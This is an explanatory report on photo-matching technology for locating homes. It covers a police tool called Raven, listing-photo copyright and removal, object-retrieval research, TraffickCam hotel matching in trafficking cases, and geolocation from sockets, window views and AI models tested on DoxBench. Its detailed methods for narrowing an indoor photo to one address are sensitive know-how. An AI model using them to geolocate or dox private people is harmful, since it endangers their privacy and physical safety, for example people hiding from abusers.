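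Digs showed VHT's photos at full size and used them, as the originals were used, to display attractive rooms. Its results linked to other Zillow pages or to shops, not to VHT. VHT was exploring ways to license its photos to home design websites, so free copying could have cost it business. All four fair use factors counted against Zillow, though the creative nature of the photos counted only slightly because they had already been published.

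The case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2023 over damages for the 2,700 photos still in dispute. Zillow argued that the photos should count as one work because VHT had registered its database as a compilation. The court decided that each photo was a separate work, according to Justia's *VHT, Inc. v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2023). These damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, so anyone who copies many listing photos without permission could owe a very large sum.

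None of this settles whether a police search tool is legal. If its makers licensed the photos for this purpose, they don't need fair use. Otherwise, they could argue that finding an address is a different purpose from showing off a room, and that the tool doesn't compete with home design websites. If they copied whole photos, stored them in a closed database and charged for access, a copyright owner could cite those facts in reply. McKeown wrote that calling a service a "search engine" doesn't decide the question and that courts must look at how it works, but too little is known about Raven to do that.

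The case was also only about copyright. It didn't cover residents' privacy, whether police need a warrant to use such a tool, or whether a court could accept evidence found with it.

### What owners can have removed

Homeowners can have many old photos removed from public websites even if they don't own the copyright. On Redfin, they claim the home through an account, verify ownership if asked, and choose to hide the listing photos. The first photo stays unless they also contact customer support. Google and Bing may still show the hidden photos for a while.

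Zillow also lets owners claim a home and remove its photos, according to *What if I've marked my photos as private*, a help page from SFAR, San Francisco's association of real estate agents. Realtor.com offers a similar process, or owners can send its support staff a deed, tax bill or other proof of ownership. It doesn't accept utility bills, according to SmartMLS's *Remove photos from Realtor.com*. These procedures are for owners, so tenants would probably have to ask their landlord.

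An agent can also ask CRMLS to stop a closed listing from appearing online. But many websites stop updating a listing once the home has sold, so the owner or agent may still have to contact each site.

None of these steps removes the photos from the MLS, and professional databases may keep them too. In Australia, the property data company Cotality lets owners hide images on its consumer website but not on its research platforms. Hiding photos also doesn't delete copies that someone has already collected. It is unclear whether Raven's gallery drops photos that owners have hidden elsewhere.

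## Can a washing machine or a fragment of a photo be enough?

If a photo shows only a washing machine, software can usually do no more than narrow the search to homes with that model, because the manufacturer sold thousands that look the same. To find one address, it needs something that sets the room apart, such as the tile behind the machine, the route of a pipe, a rust stain or the way they fit together.

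### When two objects count as one

*ILIAS* (Kordopatis-Zilos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) is a large test for software that searches for particular objects. It treats all objects that nobody could tell apart as a single class, so a photo of any unmarked washing machine of the same model counts as a correct result. That works for identifying the model, but it doesn't give police an address if the machines are in 50,000 homes.

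The same rule works for views of rooms. Two homes belong to one class if a given photo could have come from either. Suppose a gallery shows 10 million laundry rooms. One in 200 has the washing machine in the query image, one in 500 has the green tile, and one in 20 has a window in the same position. If these invented details are unrelated, the number of homes that fit is:

10,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/500 × 1/20 = 5

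The details of a house often occur together. If a builder put the same washing machine, tile and window in 300 houses, all 300 would match the photo, and showing more of the standard fittings wouldn't separate them. A chipped tile beside the window, a repair or a shelf that somebody put up later might single out one home.

Researchers trying to recognize individual cars in surveillance footage have the same problem, because license plates are often unreadable in the footage. *Learning a Repression Network for Precise Vehicle Search*, a 2017 paper, suggests using custom paint, decorations and scratches to tell apart cars of the same model and color. *Stripe-based and Attribute-aware Network* (2019) adds inspection marks on the windscreen to the list, and warns that networks describing the whole car tend to miss such small areas.

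A dent or a sticker could identify a specific washing machine in the same way. But the owner may take the machine when they move, and a match with an old listing would then lead police to the previous address.

Some experimental evidence supports relying on combinations. Yao and colleagues tested the steps of AirRoom, their room-matching system, separately and without the final count of matching points. Adding single objects to the whole-image search raised accuracy from 53.9% to 59.4%, and adding patches of neighboring objects instead raised it to 63.4%.

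### Telling near-identical objects apart

Wrocław, Poland, has hundreds of small bronze dwarf statues, many from series that share one style. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (Kargın, 2026) tested how well software tells lookalikes apart, using 1,691 photos of 306 of these statues. DINOv2, a general-purpose network with no special training on the statues, ranked the right one first for 93.1% of the photos. The best of 13 networks reached 94.7%.

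DINOv2 most often confused groups of pillar dwarves that belong to one series but stand on three different streets. In one correct result, the right group's cosine similarity was higher than the next group's only in the third decimal place. Yet lookalikes accounted for just 13.8% of DINOv2's errors, and statues with lookalikes had almost the same error rate as the others. Some of the other errors came from photos in which the background filled most of the picture and the statue was tiny. Software can apparently use small differences when a photo shows them clearly. Unlike the dwarves, though, two new washing machines of the same model may look identical.

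The number of gallery photos made a bigger difference. In a harder test, Kargın excluded gallery photos taken by the same person as the query image. DINOv2 was right for 60.4% of the queries when only one photo of the correct statue remained, compared with 92.2% when there were six or more. A listing may similarly include only one photo of the laundry room.

DINOv2's accuracy also fell by about 0.8 percentage points each time the number of statues doubled. Going from 306 candidates to 10 million takes about 15 doublings, so if the trend continued, its accuracy would fall by 12 points to about 81%. This extrapolates far beyond the data and could be too optimistic. CLIP, a weaker network, lost accuracy faster as the number of statues grew.

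Narrowing the search by location helped slightly less than narrowing it at random. When Kargın limited the search to the ten statues nearest the right one, DINOv2 scored 96.2%, compared with 96.9% for ten statues chosen at random. The pairs it confused were about twice as likely to stand within 100 meters of each other as other pairs that competed for the same query. Neighboring homes could be easy to confuse too, since they may share a builder.

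Training on lookalikes may help a network find a particular object, such as your handbag, among others of the same kind. In *FoundYou*, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish photos of each object from the most similar photos of different objects, such as a coffee mug from other mugs. Their system scored 17.8 mAP points higher on the ILIAS benchmark than PDM, an earlier system that also found photos of an object and outlined it.

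Similar training pairs are harder to collect for rooms. *FlexGlue* (2026) notes that different floors or hallways of one building often look nearly identical, but that indoor photos have no GPS tags to show they come from different places. Property listings could supply this information, since similar-looking rooms at two addresses are usually different rooms. It is unclear whether Raven's makers trained it this way.

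### One object among 100 million photos

ILIAS tests how well software can find photos of a particular object in a large gallery. Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues collected photos of 1,000 objects, including artworks, buildings and products. They used 1,232 of the photos as queries and mixed another 4,715 into a gallery of about 100 million photos from Flickr. The Flickr collection dates from 2014 and the objects first appeared in public after that, so none of the Flickr photos could be a correct answer.

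ILIAS leaves out generic objects because of its rule about classes. For example, it excludes a new cutlery holder because the Flickr photos might already include a nearly identical one, and it also excludes smartphones that look like plain black screens. A plain white washing machine would probably have failed the same check, so the ILIAS scores are for objects that are easier to recognize than the one in 404 Media's example.

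Even so, the best whole-image search scored only 31.3 mAP, and some ten-year-old networks scored as low as 1.3. The score depends on the ranks of all the correct photos, so 31.3 doesn't mean the software was wrong 69% of the time. Each object had nearly five correct photos on average, and it was often small or partly hidden in them. In a later study, a network that scored 26.5 still ranked a correct photo first for 55% of the queries.

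Small objects were a major weakness. The researchers divided the correct gallery photos into four equal groups by how much of the picture the object filled. Of the correct photos that one network ranked in the top ten, 43% came from the group with the largest objects and 7% from the group with the smallest. Of those it ranked below 1,000th, 11% came from the group with the largest objects and 41% from the group with the smallest.

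Cropping the correct gallery photos to the object and enlarging them raised this network's score from 28.9 to 69.4. Blanking out the surroundings without enlarging the object raised it to 62.4. These figures exaggerate what a real tool could gain, because the researchers knew which photos were correct and left the other 100 million unchanged. But they suggest that the network could often recognize the object once the rest of the scene was removed.

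The difficulty of a search also depends on how many other photos are in the gallery and what they show. The network scored 41.8 with five million random Flickr photos in the gallery, and 28.9 with all 100 million. Five million photos of similar kinds of objects were about as hard to search as 26 million random ones. A gallery of property listings is full of kitchens, bathrooms and laundry rooms, so it would probably be harder to search than a random gallery of the same size.

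### Why close-ups and wide photos match poorly

Listing photos usually show as much of a room as possible, while a query image may show little more than a washing machine. When a photographer steps back, the machine fills a smaller share of the picture, and fewer pixels record its details. *Beyond Resolution* (Meivar, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these two changes does more to prevent a match.

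One experiment used 3,021 digital 3D objects, with a picture of each generated at five camera distances. The farthest distance was 3.3 times the nearest, and the angle, lighting and gray background stayed the same. Twelve networks were tested on matching each object's picture at one distance with its picture at another. At the widest gap, the best network ranked the right picture first only 12.6% of the time. The pictures being searched included all the other objects at every distance, so a different object that filled a similar share of the picture could outrank the right one.

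To separate the two effects, the researchers cropped both pictures tightly around the object and enlarged the crops to the same size. The object then filled both pictures, but the distant one was still blurrier, so any remaining failures came from lost resolution. For DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2, top-1 accuracy rose from 78.5% to 96.0%. These figures are higher than 12.6% because they average all the distance gaps and come from a smaller gallery. The share of failures due to resolution was:

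(100 − 96.0) / (100 − 78.5) = 4.0 / 21.5 = 19%

The other 81% occurred because the object filled a different share of each picture. This mismatch explained at least 80% of the failures for nine of the 12 networks. It explained 44% and 60% for two networks trained on pictures with text, and 17% for one designed to reconstruct 3D scenes.

In another experiment, the object's pixels stayed the same while the gray background around them grew. When the object filled 1/36 of the picture, the cosine similarity to the embedding of the full-frame object was only 0.77, so the gray space alone had changed the embedding. In a real listing photo, that space would contain a sink, a door and a floor.

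All 12 networks did better with a close-up as the query image and a wide view in the gallery than the other way round. Searching listing photos with a photo of a washing machine is therefore the easier case. The advantage was modest for some networks. DINOv3-L, for example, scored 0.715 in this direction and 0.668 in the other, on a scale that gives 1 point for a correct result in first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third.

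On ILIAS, DINOv3-L did worst when the object filled a much larger share of the query image than of the correct gallery photos:

| Object's share of the query image, compared with the gallery photos | Queries | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 85 | 74.1% |
| 1 to 3 times as large | 479 | 62.8% |
| 3 to 10 times as large | 543 | 52.3% |
| More than 10 times as large | 125 | 23.2% |

The high score in the first row doesn't contradict the advantage for close-ups, because the groups contain different objects and different amounts of mismatch. The controlled test compared the same objects in both directions.

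A washing machine could easily fall into the last group. If it fills 90% of the query image and 8% of the listing photo, its share differs by a factor of about 11. An ordinary whole-image search would then often miss the right listing, even if the machine had an unmistakable sticker on the door.

### Comparing the query with parts of each photo

One solution is to shrink the query image. Meivar and colleagues placed it on a gray background at several sizes and averaged the embeddings, without changing the gallery. With a refinement that made the network ignore the gray areas, top-1 accuracy on ILIAS rose from 55.0% to 59.2%. In the group with the largest mismatch, accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, to 25.6%.

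Cropping the gallery photos worked much better. The software first chose 1,000 candidates for each query by comparing whole images. A second program found up to 50 regions in each candidate that seemed to contain an object, and the network computed an embedding for each region. The software then re-ranked the candidates by their best-matching region. This raised mAP from 26.5 to 42.0 and top-1 accuracy from 55.0% to 76.0%. Even a perfect re-ranking of those 1,000 candidates would have scored only 50.9 mAP, because the first search had missed many of the correct photos.

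Each photo had about 31 regions on average, so preparing one took about 32 times as much computation as producing a single embedding, although the software has to do this only once.

Because Choi and colleagues divide every gallery photo into a grid, their method doesn't need to find objects. With grids of up to 16 pieces, it raised DINOv3's score from 21.8 to 43.0 mAP on a version of ILIAS with five million difficult photos. It helped most with objects that were small or off-center. When the object filled most of the gallery photo, comparing whole images worked better.

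A fixed grid can also cut a washing machine in half. On a much smaller gallery, ordinary grids scored 65.2 mAP, overlapping pieces 70.0, and regions drawn around objects 84.2, so crop position made a large difference. The grid method didn't improve accuracy for Kargın's dwarves, perhaps because many photographers had already centered the statue.

Choi and colleagues also measured how well the best-matching piece overlapped the object. Some searches ranked all the correct photos first even though the overlap was poor. Software searching for a home could likewise pick the right listing because of a similar door, with little evidence from the washing machine.

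### Finding an object is different from finding a home

These methods could make it much easier to find a washing machine in the corner of a listing photo, but better cropping could make it harder to identify the right home. Meivar and colleagues estimated that about half the benefit of cropping on ILIAS came from removing the object's surroundings. Removing them helps when they are irrelevant, but in a laundry room they may be the only evidence that distinguishes one home from another.

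If the software crops every listing photo to the washing machine alone, the right home's score goes up, but so do the scores of all the other homes with the same washing machine model. A crop that includes some of the tile and the pipe would be more useful, much as patches worked better than single objects in AirRoom.

Top-1 accuracy of 76% on ILIAS doesn't mean Raven would find the right home 76% of the time. Every ILIAS query had a correct answer in the gallery, while many homes have no usable listing photo. The objects were distinctive, and most query images had clean backgrounds. A result counted as correct if it showed the right object, even if the object had been moved to another building.

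Matching photos to homes could be easier in one respect, because a photo may show several fixed details of the room. If it shows only an unmarked washing machine, though, picking the right home among those with that model should be close to a random guess. The odds could be much better if the photo shows unusual tile, an old pipe and part of a window. None of these studies measured either case.

### What a fragment has to keep

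Cropping a photo can't add evidence, because two homes that look the same in the full picture also look the same in any part of it. But a crop can make the search easier by removing things that have changed since the listing, such as a laundry basket or a new cabinet, so what a fragment shows matters more than its size.

One crop of the laundry room photo shows the washing machine's dial and detergent drawer in sharp focus. It contains many local features, but every machine of that model has the same ones. A smaller crop shows four green tiles, one of them chipped, next to the corner of the window. Far fewer homes could match this crop, even though it contains fewer features.

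AirRoom's results provide little evidence about very plain fragments. Yao and colleagues removed pictures that showed only walls or floors because they contained too little information. A patch of white wall would match thousands of homes about equally well.

The useful detail also has to be visible in the listing. ILIAS counts two photos as a match only if they show some of the same part of an object. Rooms have the same limitation, so the chipped tile doesn't help if the listing photo faces the opposite wall.

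Even if the photo shows the right wall, the detail may be too small to see. A photo 2,000 pixels wide that shows four meters of wall has one pixel for every two millimeters, so a hairline crack would probably disappear. Meivar and colleagues reduced photos to 768 pixels on the longer side before computing embeddings, which would leave one pixel for about every five millimeters. Resolution had little effect on most networks in their controlled test, but the differences between those objects were still visible in small pictures. Resolution would matter much more if two laundry rooms differed only by a crack. Software could select candidates using small versions of the photos, then examine the originals.

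A high similarity score can't show whether a fragment is distinctive, because the dial might match a listing photo better than the chipped tile does. The gap between the top two results is more informative. Kargın set the software to accept 90% of the photos whose statue was in the gallery, then tested it on photos of statues that weren't. DINOv2 wrongly matched 38.3% of these photos when it required a minimum similarity score, and 19.6% when it required a minimum gap between the best two statues.

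Even a large gap between the top match and the rest can mislead police when coverage is low. If 50 homes have the same washing machine but only one of them has a laundry room photo in the gallery, that home could rank first by a wide margin. The other 49 would fit the query image just as well, but the software would have no laundry room photos of them to compare.

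## What hotel-room matching shows about interiors

Of the places where researchers have tested photo matching on a large scale, hotel rooms are the most similar to private homes. In both cases, the query image may be a badly lit phone picture, while most of the photos being searched are promotional. NCMEC also uses hotel matching in real investigations, so there is some evidence from the field as well as experiments.

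### A million photos of 50,000 hotels

The gallery in *Hotels-50K* contains 1,027,871 photos of 50,000 hotels around the world. Most came from travel websites such as Expedia, which supplied about 20 per hotel. Another 55,061 came from travelers who photographed their rooms with TraffickCam, a free phone app, and these cover 13,900 of the hotels.

The researchers tested their search with 17,954 photos that other travelers had taken in 5,000 of the hotels in the gallery. None of these travelers had contributed to the gallery, because two pictures taken by one person on one phone would be too easy to match. Investigators often cover the victim in a photo before searching, for privacy and legal reasons, so the researchers also ran the test with person-shaped masks over the photos. The largest masks filled up to 85% of the picture's height.

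With no mask, the software ranked the right hotel first for 8.1% of the photos and in the top 100 for 34.8%. With the largest masks, those figures fell to 4.2% and 24.0%. A random guess would be right once in 50,000 tries, so the software's first result for unmasked photos was right about 4,000 times as often as chance. The results are still poor for anyone who needs a single address, but they are more useful to an investigator willing to look through 100 hotels.

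Training on masked photos may have helped the network cope with masks. The researchers also rotated and cropped the training photos and changed their colors. A network trained without any of these changes did just as well on complete photos. With medium-sized masks, which are roughly the size of those in real cases, its top-1 accuracy was 3.5%, compared with 5.9% for the network trained on the altered photos. Police looking for a home may also have to cover a victim in a photo, so similar training would probably help.

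Recognizing the hotel chain was much easier than recognizing the specific hotel, because branches of a chain often have the same bedding and furniture. The top result came from the right chain for 42.5% of the photos.

### Why promotional photos aren't enough

Travelers' photos made up only about 5% of the collection, but without them top-1 accuracy fell from 8.1% to 4.7% and top-100 accuracy from 36.0% to 20.0%. Both networks in this comparison were trained without masks or other changes to the photos. It is unclear whether the researchers also removed the travelers' photos from the gallery, which would by itself have made the search harder.

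A hotel's own photographers choose its nicest rooms and light them well. Travelers take pictures at odd angles with luggage on the floor, and the photos in trafficking cases look more like the travelers' pictures. Stylianou and colleagues found in 2017 that good, consistent lighting is a drawback in training photos, because a network can learn to ignore differences in lighting only if its training photos include them. Their network, trained on both kinds of photo, responded to details such as the shape of a headboard or the pattern of a carpet. General-purpose networks often responded to clutter or to a window so bright it looked white.

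Property listing photos resemble the hotels' promotional photos, while a query image could easily come from a phone. If Raven's network trained only on listings, it could have the same weakness. Training on photos from two sales of each home might not solve this, because professionals may have taken both sets in good light. Raven's makers would also need ordinary photos of rooms that appear in listings. Those are harder to get from private homes than from hotels, where guests with phones arrive every day.

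Promotional photos can also be too small. Aftab, Adams and Scanlon (*Plug to Place*, 2025) left travel-website photos out of a test that used electrical sockets as clues, because the sockets were barely visible at 350 × 233 pixels. Travelers' photos in the same collection were 1,024 × 768. Small copies of listing photos would have the same problem.

### Why later scores are higher

Later studies report much higher accuracy than 8.1%. Some of the improvement is real, but much of the difference comes from easier tests.

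One improvement came from a change in training. The original network had to give similar embeddings to all the photos from one hotel, even if one showed a bed and another a toilet. Such photos have almost nothing in common, so the network had to memorize them. Stylianou and colleagues reported in 2019 that top-1 accuracy rose from about 8% to 16% when training brought together the embeddings of only the most similar photos from each hotel. They describe the 16% as a result on training data, so the gain on new photos may have been smaller. Homes pose the same problem, because a kitchen and a bathroom at one address may look nothing alike. Pairs of photos showing the same room should therefore be more useful for training than pairs that share only an address.

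In 2021, Kamath and colleagues released Hotel-ID, a smaller collection with 97,527 training photos of 7,770 hotels, all taken by travelers. They tested four networks on 12,400 other photos. The top guess was correct for 12.2% of photos with the worst network and 49.3% with the best. The best network sorted photos into known hotels, with one output for each. Kamath and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because the world has over half a million hotels and developers would have to retrain the network whenever a new one was added. This problem would be worse for homes, which are far more numerous.

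The best network trained by comparing embeddings directly scored 36.0%. It had learned from the larger *Hotels-50K* collection, which overlaps with Hotel-ID.

A network trained to sort photos of some hotels can also compute embeddings for others, but the Hotel-ID test didn't measure how well this works because every hotel in it also appeared in the training photos. *Revisiting Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID* (Feizi, Casanova and colleagues, 2022) reorganized both collections to measure this. It made separate tests for hotels in the training photos, new hotels from chains in the training photos, and new hotels from other chains.

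On the larger collection, one of Feizi and colleagues' best networks had top-1 accuracy of 42.6% for familiar hotels, 72.4% for new hotels in familiar chains and 67.9% for new chains. They attribute the lower accuracy for familiar hotels to that test having far more hotels and fewer photos of each. It had 11,532 hotels with an average of 4.4 photos each, while the test of new hotels in familiar chains had 1,728 hotels with about 21 photos each.

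They also measured the chance that two photos from the same hotel will have a higher similarity score than two photos from different hotels. This measure depends less on the number of hotels, and guessing would score 50%. The same network scored 94.2% for familiar hotels, 92.4% for new hotels in familiar chains and 87.4% for new chains. Networks get worse at telling places apart when the decor is new to them. A tool for homes would constantly encounter new decor unless its makers retrained it on every new listing.

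The team also found identical photos filed under different hotels. Removing them reduced the number of hotel labels from 50,000 to 45,438. Property listings may contain similar errors.

The highest-scoring method, which Bhavanasi and Stylianou described in 2023, uses a separate network for each type of object and combines their outputs. According to a summary by Aftab and colleagues, its top-1 accuracy was nearly 80% on 3,110 hotels, compared with 60% for a conventional method that used the whole image.

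That 20-point gain is better evidence for the object-based method than the 80% itself, because it comes from comparing two methods on the same collection. Stylianou, Brachman and colleagues (2024) tested a simpler version in *Design and Evaluation of Camera-Centric Mobile Crowdsourcing Applications*. They had a single network predict the hotel from each object in a photo, then chose the hotel with the most votes. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 58.3%, a much smaller gain.

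Voting works best when the objects are distinctive, since a vote based on a common washing machine would be almost random. Aftab and colleagues also cite research in which including a moderate amount of the surrounding scene made object matching more accurate, but including too much made ambiguous scenes harder to recognize. AirRoom's patches of neighboring objects helped for a similar reason.

The main results are hard to compare because the tests differ so much:

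| Year | Hotels in the test | Did the network train on these hotels? | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 320 | No | 19% |
| 2019 | 50,000 | Yes | 8.1% |
| 2021 | 7,770 | Yes | 49.3% |
| 2022 | 11,532 | Yes | 42.6% |
| 2022 | 1,728 | No, but it knew the chains | 72.4% |
| 2022 | 1,365 | No, and the chains were new | 67.9% |
| 2023 | 3,110 | Yes | Nearly 80% |

The first row is from an early TraffickCam test by Stylianou and colleagues. The right hotel was in the top 100 for 80% of the photos, compared with 34.8% in the 2019 test. The 2019 result is still more impressive, because that test used 50,000 hotels rather than 320. Picking 100 photos at random would have included the right hotel only about 0.2% of the time in the 2019 test, compared with 27% in the earlier one.

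The type of query image matters too. The 2017, 2019 and 2021 tests used only travelers' photos as queries. The 2022 test by Feizi and colleagues also used promotional photos from travel websites, and some of these may have been matched with others from the same photo shoot. If so, its scores are a poor guide to how well software can match a phone picture with a listing.

### How TraffickCam works

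Travelers using the app choose their hotel from a list of those nearby, enter the room number and photograph the bedroom and bathroom. They stay anonymous, but the app sends their GPS location so the system can check that they are at the hotel. This prevents many mislabeled photos, whether someone picked the wrong hotel by accident or to mislead investigators.

The app came out in June 2016. By October 2017, travelers had uploaded more than 188,000 photos from nearly 27,000 hotels, according to Stylianou and colleagues. Including pictures from travel websites, the database had 2.85 million photos of 254,000 hotels. Only about one hotel in ten had any travelers' photos, and those hotels weren't a random sample. Kamath and colleagues note that people send more pictures from tourist destinations than from roadside motels.

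A later version of the app also collects close-ups. An investigator might want to search for a single object, such as an unusual lamp, so the developers tested a design that asks travelers to photograph individual objects and label them. They recruited 100 people, mostly students, and gave each one of three versions of the app. People took 9.7 photos on average with the version that required the most labeling, and 7.4 with the version that required none. After the developers added the new design to the public app, the average contribution rose from 3.7 photos to 10.1, though other changes to the app may have helped. A gallery of listings probably has few close-ups like these.

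An investigator covers the victim in the query image before the image leaves their computer. They can limit the search to a particular area. The software returns the most similar photos, and the investigator can open any of them to see more pictures of that hotel.

The developers have also tried coloring the parts of two photos that the network treats as similar. In an example from Stylianou and colleagues, photos of two different hotels had a high similarity score. The colors showed that the network had matched two similar headboards, but also the bedding in one room with the carpet in the other. An investigator who saw this would have good reason to doubt the match.

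Investigators can also reject a correct match. This may happen when the software finds the right hotel but displays a photo in which the shared details are hard to see. Accuracy tests count the match as a success even though it produces no lead. A tool for homes could have the same problem if it found the right house but showed police a photo of a different side of the laundry room.

### Who can search it

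In 2017, police working on sex trafficking cases could apply for access to the search tool. By 2021, the developers had limited it to NCMEC, which handles only cases involving minors. Kamath and colleagues explain that police could otherwise use the tool to target sex workers or to find undocumented immigrants photographed in hotels. The system monitors for unusual searches and signs of password sharing. The developers have also released only small parts of the database, so that others can't easily build a copy.

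Another danger is that an aggrieved partner could use the tool to find an ex in hiding, according to Global Sisters Report's *Sisters inspire help fund app used anti trafficking work*. The search tool was still closed to the public in May 2026, according to Hoodline's *St Louis Travel App Turns Hotel Snapshots Into Predator Hunting Ammo* (2026).

These risks are at least as serious for homes. A hotel guest may have left by the time someone identifies the room, but a resident will probably still live in the home. It is unclear what limits apply to searches with Raven.

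### What is known about solved cases

Melissa Snow, who runs NCMEC's child sex trafficking programs, gives the most detailed recent account of TraffickCam's use in *Using Modern Tools to Counter Human Trafficking* (2025). She told a congressional subcommittee that NCMEC had resolved "numerous cases" with TraffickCam, and described two of them.

In the first case, a 17-year-old girl went missing from Ohio. NCMEC found an online escort ad, posted in California, that seemed to show her. A TraffickCam search with a photo from the ad returned several rooms with the same bathroom countertops, sinks and towel holders, all in one hotel chain. NCMEC then limited the search to the places where the ad had offered her and found an exact match. It gave the result to police, and the girl was safe 46 days after she went missing.

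The photo alone identified only the hotel chain, and NCMEC needed the location in the ad to identify the specific hotel. Snow doesn't say whether police found the girl at that hotel, so it is hard to tell how much the match helped.

In the second case, police in New Jersey sent an ad to NCMEC, where staff recognized a 16-year-old who was missing from New York. TraffickCam found a hotel in Pennsylvania with the same unusual bedspread, an accent wall in the same color and similar flooring. Snow lists the case as resolved but doesn't say what happened to the child after the match.

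The testimony includes no total for TraffickCam, although it does include one for Spotlight, a tool that searches escort ads for missing children and had produced 3,333 positive matches since 2020. Two successes chosen for a hearing can show that TraffickCam sometimes works, but to work out how often, you would need to know how many searches NCMEC had run, how many led to the right hotel and how many led to a wrong one.

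The cases suggest that a search can be useful even when its accuracy is low. An investigator can look through 100 results, recognize a hotel chain and combine it with a city named in an ad. A tool that gave only one address would lose some of this benefit.

### How homes differ from hotels

A hotel search can succeed without finding the room in the query image, because the tests count a photo of any room in the right hotel as correct. The 20 or so promotional photos of a large hotel may leave out most of its rooms. *Hotels-50K* explains that geometric checks are therefore a poor fit for hotels. Two rooms may have the same headboard and lamp in different positions.

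With a home, the software can often compare two photos of the same physical room. The window, tile and pipes should be in the same positions unless somebody has renovated. Re-ranking by consistent local features should therefore work better for homes than for hotels, and the 8.1% in the 2019 test could underestimate what is possible with homes. The owner's repairs and choices may also make a home easier to recognize than a hotel room that a chain furnished like several hundred others.

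Homes are harder to match in other ways. The United States has about 300 times as many housing units as the world has hotels, based on Kamath and colleagues' figure of half a million hotels. Hotels advertise all year, and travelers keep adding photos that show renovations, while a home may have no new photos until its next sale.

A partial match is also less useful for a home than for a hotel. Investigators who recognize a hotel chain can look up its branches and call the ones in the right city. But there may be no list of the houses that share a builder's standard kitchen, and investigators may not know which city the query image is from.

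Short-term rentals fall between hotel rooms and private homes. Feizi and colleagues point out that hotel staff now receive training to spot trafficking, and that traffickers are increasingly using alternatives such as Airbnbs. Even a complete collection of hotel photos would miss these rentals. A gallery could cover them better than most private homes, because owners advertise them with interior photos and guests could photograph them as they do hotel rooms. But the ads may give only an approximate location, as they did in the Irish study.

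## What can be inferred without a matching photo

If a home has no photos in the gallery, investigators can still use clues in the room, but these usually indicate a region rather than an address. Researchers have tried to infer location from electrical sockets, from views through windows, and with AI models that reason from many small clues.

### From a socket to a list of countries

Countries have their own standards for electrical sockets, so the shape of the holes gives a rough idea of where a room is. Aftab and colleagues built a system that finds a socket in a photo, identifies its type, and looks up which countries use that type.

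For the first step, they trained a detector on pictures of sockets and of switch panels, which software easily confuses with sockets. About 87% of its detections were correct, and it found more than three-quarters of the target objects.

The second step sorts sockets into 12 types instead of the 14 used worldwide, because the types in two pairs look almost the same in a photo. Types J and N, for example, differ by only two millimeters in the position of one pin. The network identified the right type in 91.2% of 490 test pictures. A later version, which could also reject light switches and thermostats, was right for 87.7% of a different set of 175 pictures.

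The researchers then ran the whole system on 44,630 of the travelers' hotel photos from TraffickCam. After rejecting objects that only looked like sockets, the system found 2,366 sockets, and 83.1% of them were in countries that use the type it identified. Among the 1,212 sockets that the network classified with at least 90% confidence, the share was 96.3%.

The 96.3% is how often the system named a socket type used in the country where the photo was taken, not how often it identified the country itself. Type C is used in 65 countries, and type B, the grounded socket in most American homes, is used in 28. Only type H pointed to a single country. Many countries also use more than one type, so if the system mistook a type B socket in an American room for type A, the answer still counted as correct.

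Few photos are suitable for this method. Only about 10% of the hotel photos showed a socket, which typically filled 1.4% of the picture. The 1,212 confident results came from at most 2.7% of the photos. But police may have several pictures of the same room, and Aftab and colleagues suggest grouping photos by scene so that a socket in one can help locate the others.

The tool searches US property listings, so if the laundry room has a British socket, the home is very unlikely to be in the gallery, and any address the software returns is almost certainly wrong. American sockets would hardly narrow the search, because nearly every home in the gallery has them.

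### The view through a window

A window can give a much more precise location than a socket. In *Inside Out Visual Place Recognition* (2021), Ibrahimi, van Noord and colleagues matched the view outside with a gallery of 6.4 million street images from 269,463 spots in central Amsterdam, so the gallery didn't need any photos of the room. They collected 1,000 indoor photos with a view of the street, used 500 to develop the system and tested it on the other 500, which came from the travel website TripAdvisor. The Dutch national police supported the research.

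Most of an indoor photo doesn't help this kind of search, because the street images don't show the furniture. The network had to learn to ignore the room, but the researchers didn't have enough real photos to teach it. They made artificial ones by covering street images with pictures of rooms, so that the street showed only through the window. Then they trained the network with a triplet loss to match each artificial photo with another image of the same street. On artificial test photos, this raised top-1 accuracy from 19.6% to 47.4%.

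Real photos were much harder. The table shows how often the system found a street image within 50 meters of the right place, using galleries of different sizes:

| Images in the gallery | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy with re-ranking | Top-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 20.6% | 10.8% | 93.4% |
| 100,000 | 7.0% | 8.4% | 62.4% |
| 1 million | 2.8% | 5.6% | 25.4% |
| 6.4 million | 1.4% | 4.2% | 10.4% |

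Re-ranking the first 100 results made the top result less accurate with the smallest gallery but more accurate with the larger ones. With the full gallery, the top result was still wrong about 96% of the time.

Ibrahimi and colleagues also tried using a second network to find the window and gray out everything else. This worked slightly better on artificial photos, with a top-1 accuracy of 52.0%. On the real test photos, accuracy was only 3.0% with the smallest gallery, and the method never ranked a correct image first with the full one. The second network may have had trouble finding the windows in real photos.

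The test photos were easier to match than many that police would have. The researchers had checked by eye that every view could be matched with a street image, and only about 5% of their indoor photos showed the street at night. They avoided taking pictures in residential areas, so most of the photos came from hotels, restaurants and public buildings. A home's laundry room window may have frosted glass or look out on a fence. In central Amsterdam, dozens of homes can be within 50 meters of a given spot. But these networks are now five years old, and current ones would probably do better.

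### Reasoning from many clues

General-purpose AI models can combine clues that would mean little on their own, such as the style of a roof, the trees behind it and the color of a trash bin. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on DoxBench, a set of 500 photos that the researchers took with iPhones in six areas of California.

Researchers measured how often an AI model's guess of where a photo was taken fell within 1,850 feet (about 564 meters) of the right place, the distance that California's privacy law uses to define a precise location. The seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, averaged 11.61% on their first guess. The average for all 13 models was 9.4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 19.7%. The 268 people tested, who had little experience of locating photos but could search the internet, scored 6.0%.

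Some models scored badly because they often didn't give an address. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, in its reasoning mode, gave a usable answer for only 9.5% of the photos, and every missing answer counted as a failure. Without the two Claude models, the reasoning models averaged 14.6%.

A guess within 564 meters leaves a square kilometer to search, but the models were sometimes more precise. OpenAI's o3 named the right census block, which is often a single city block, for 34 photos.

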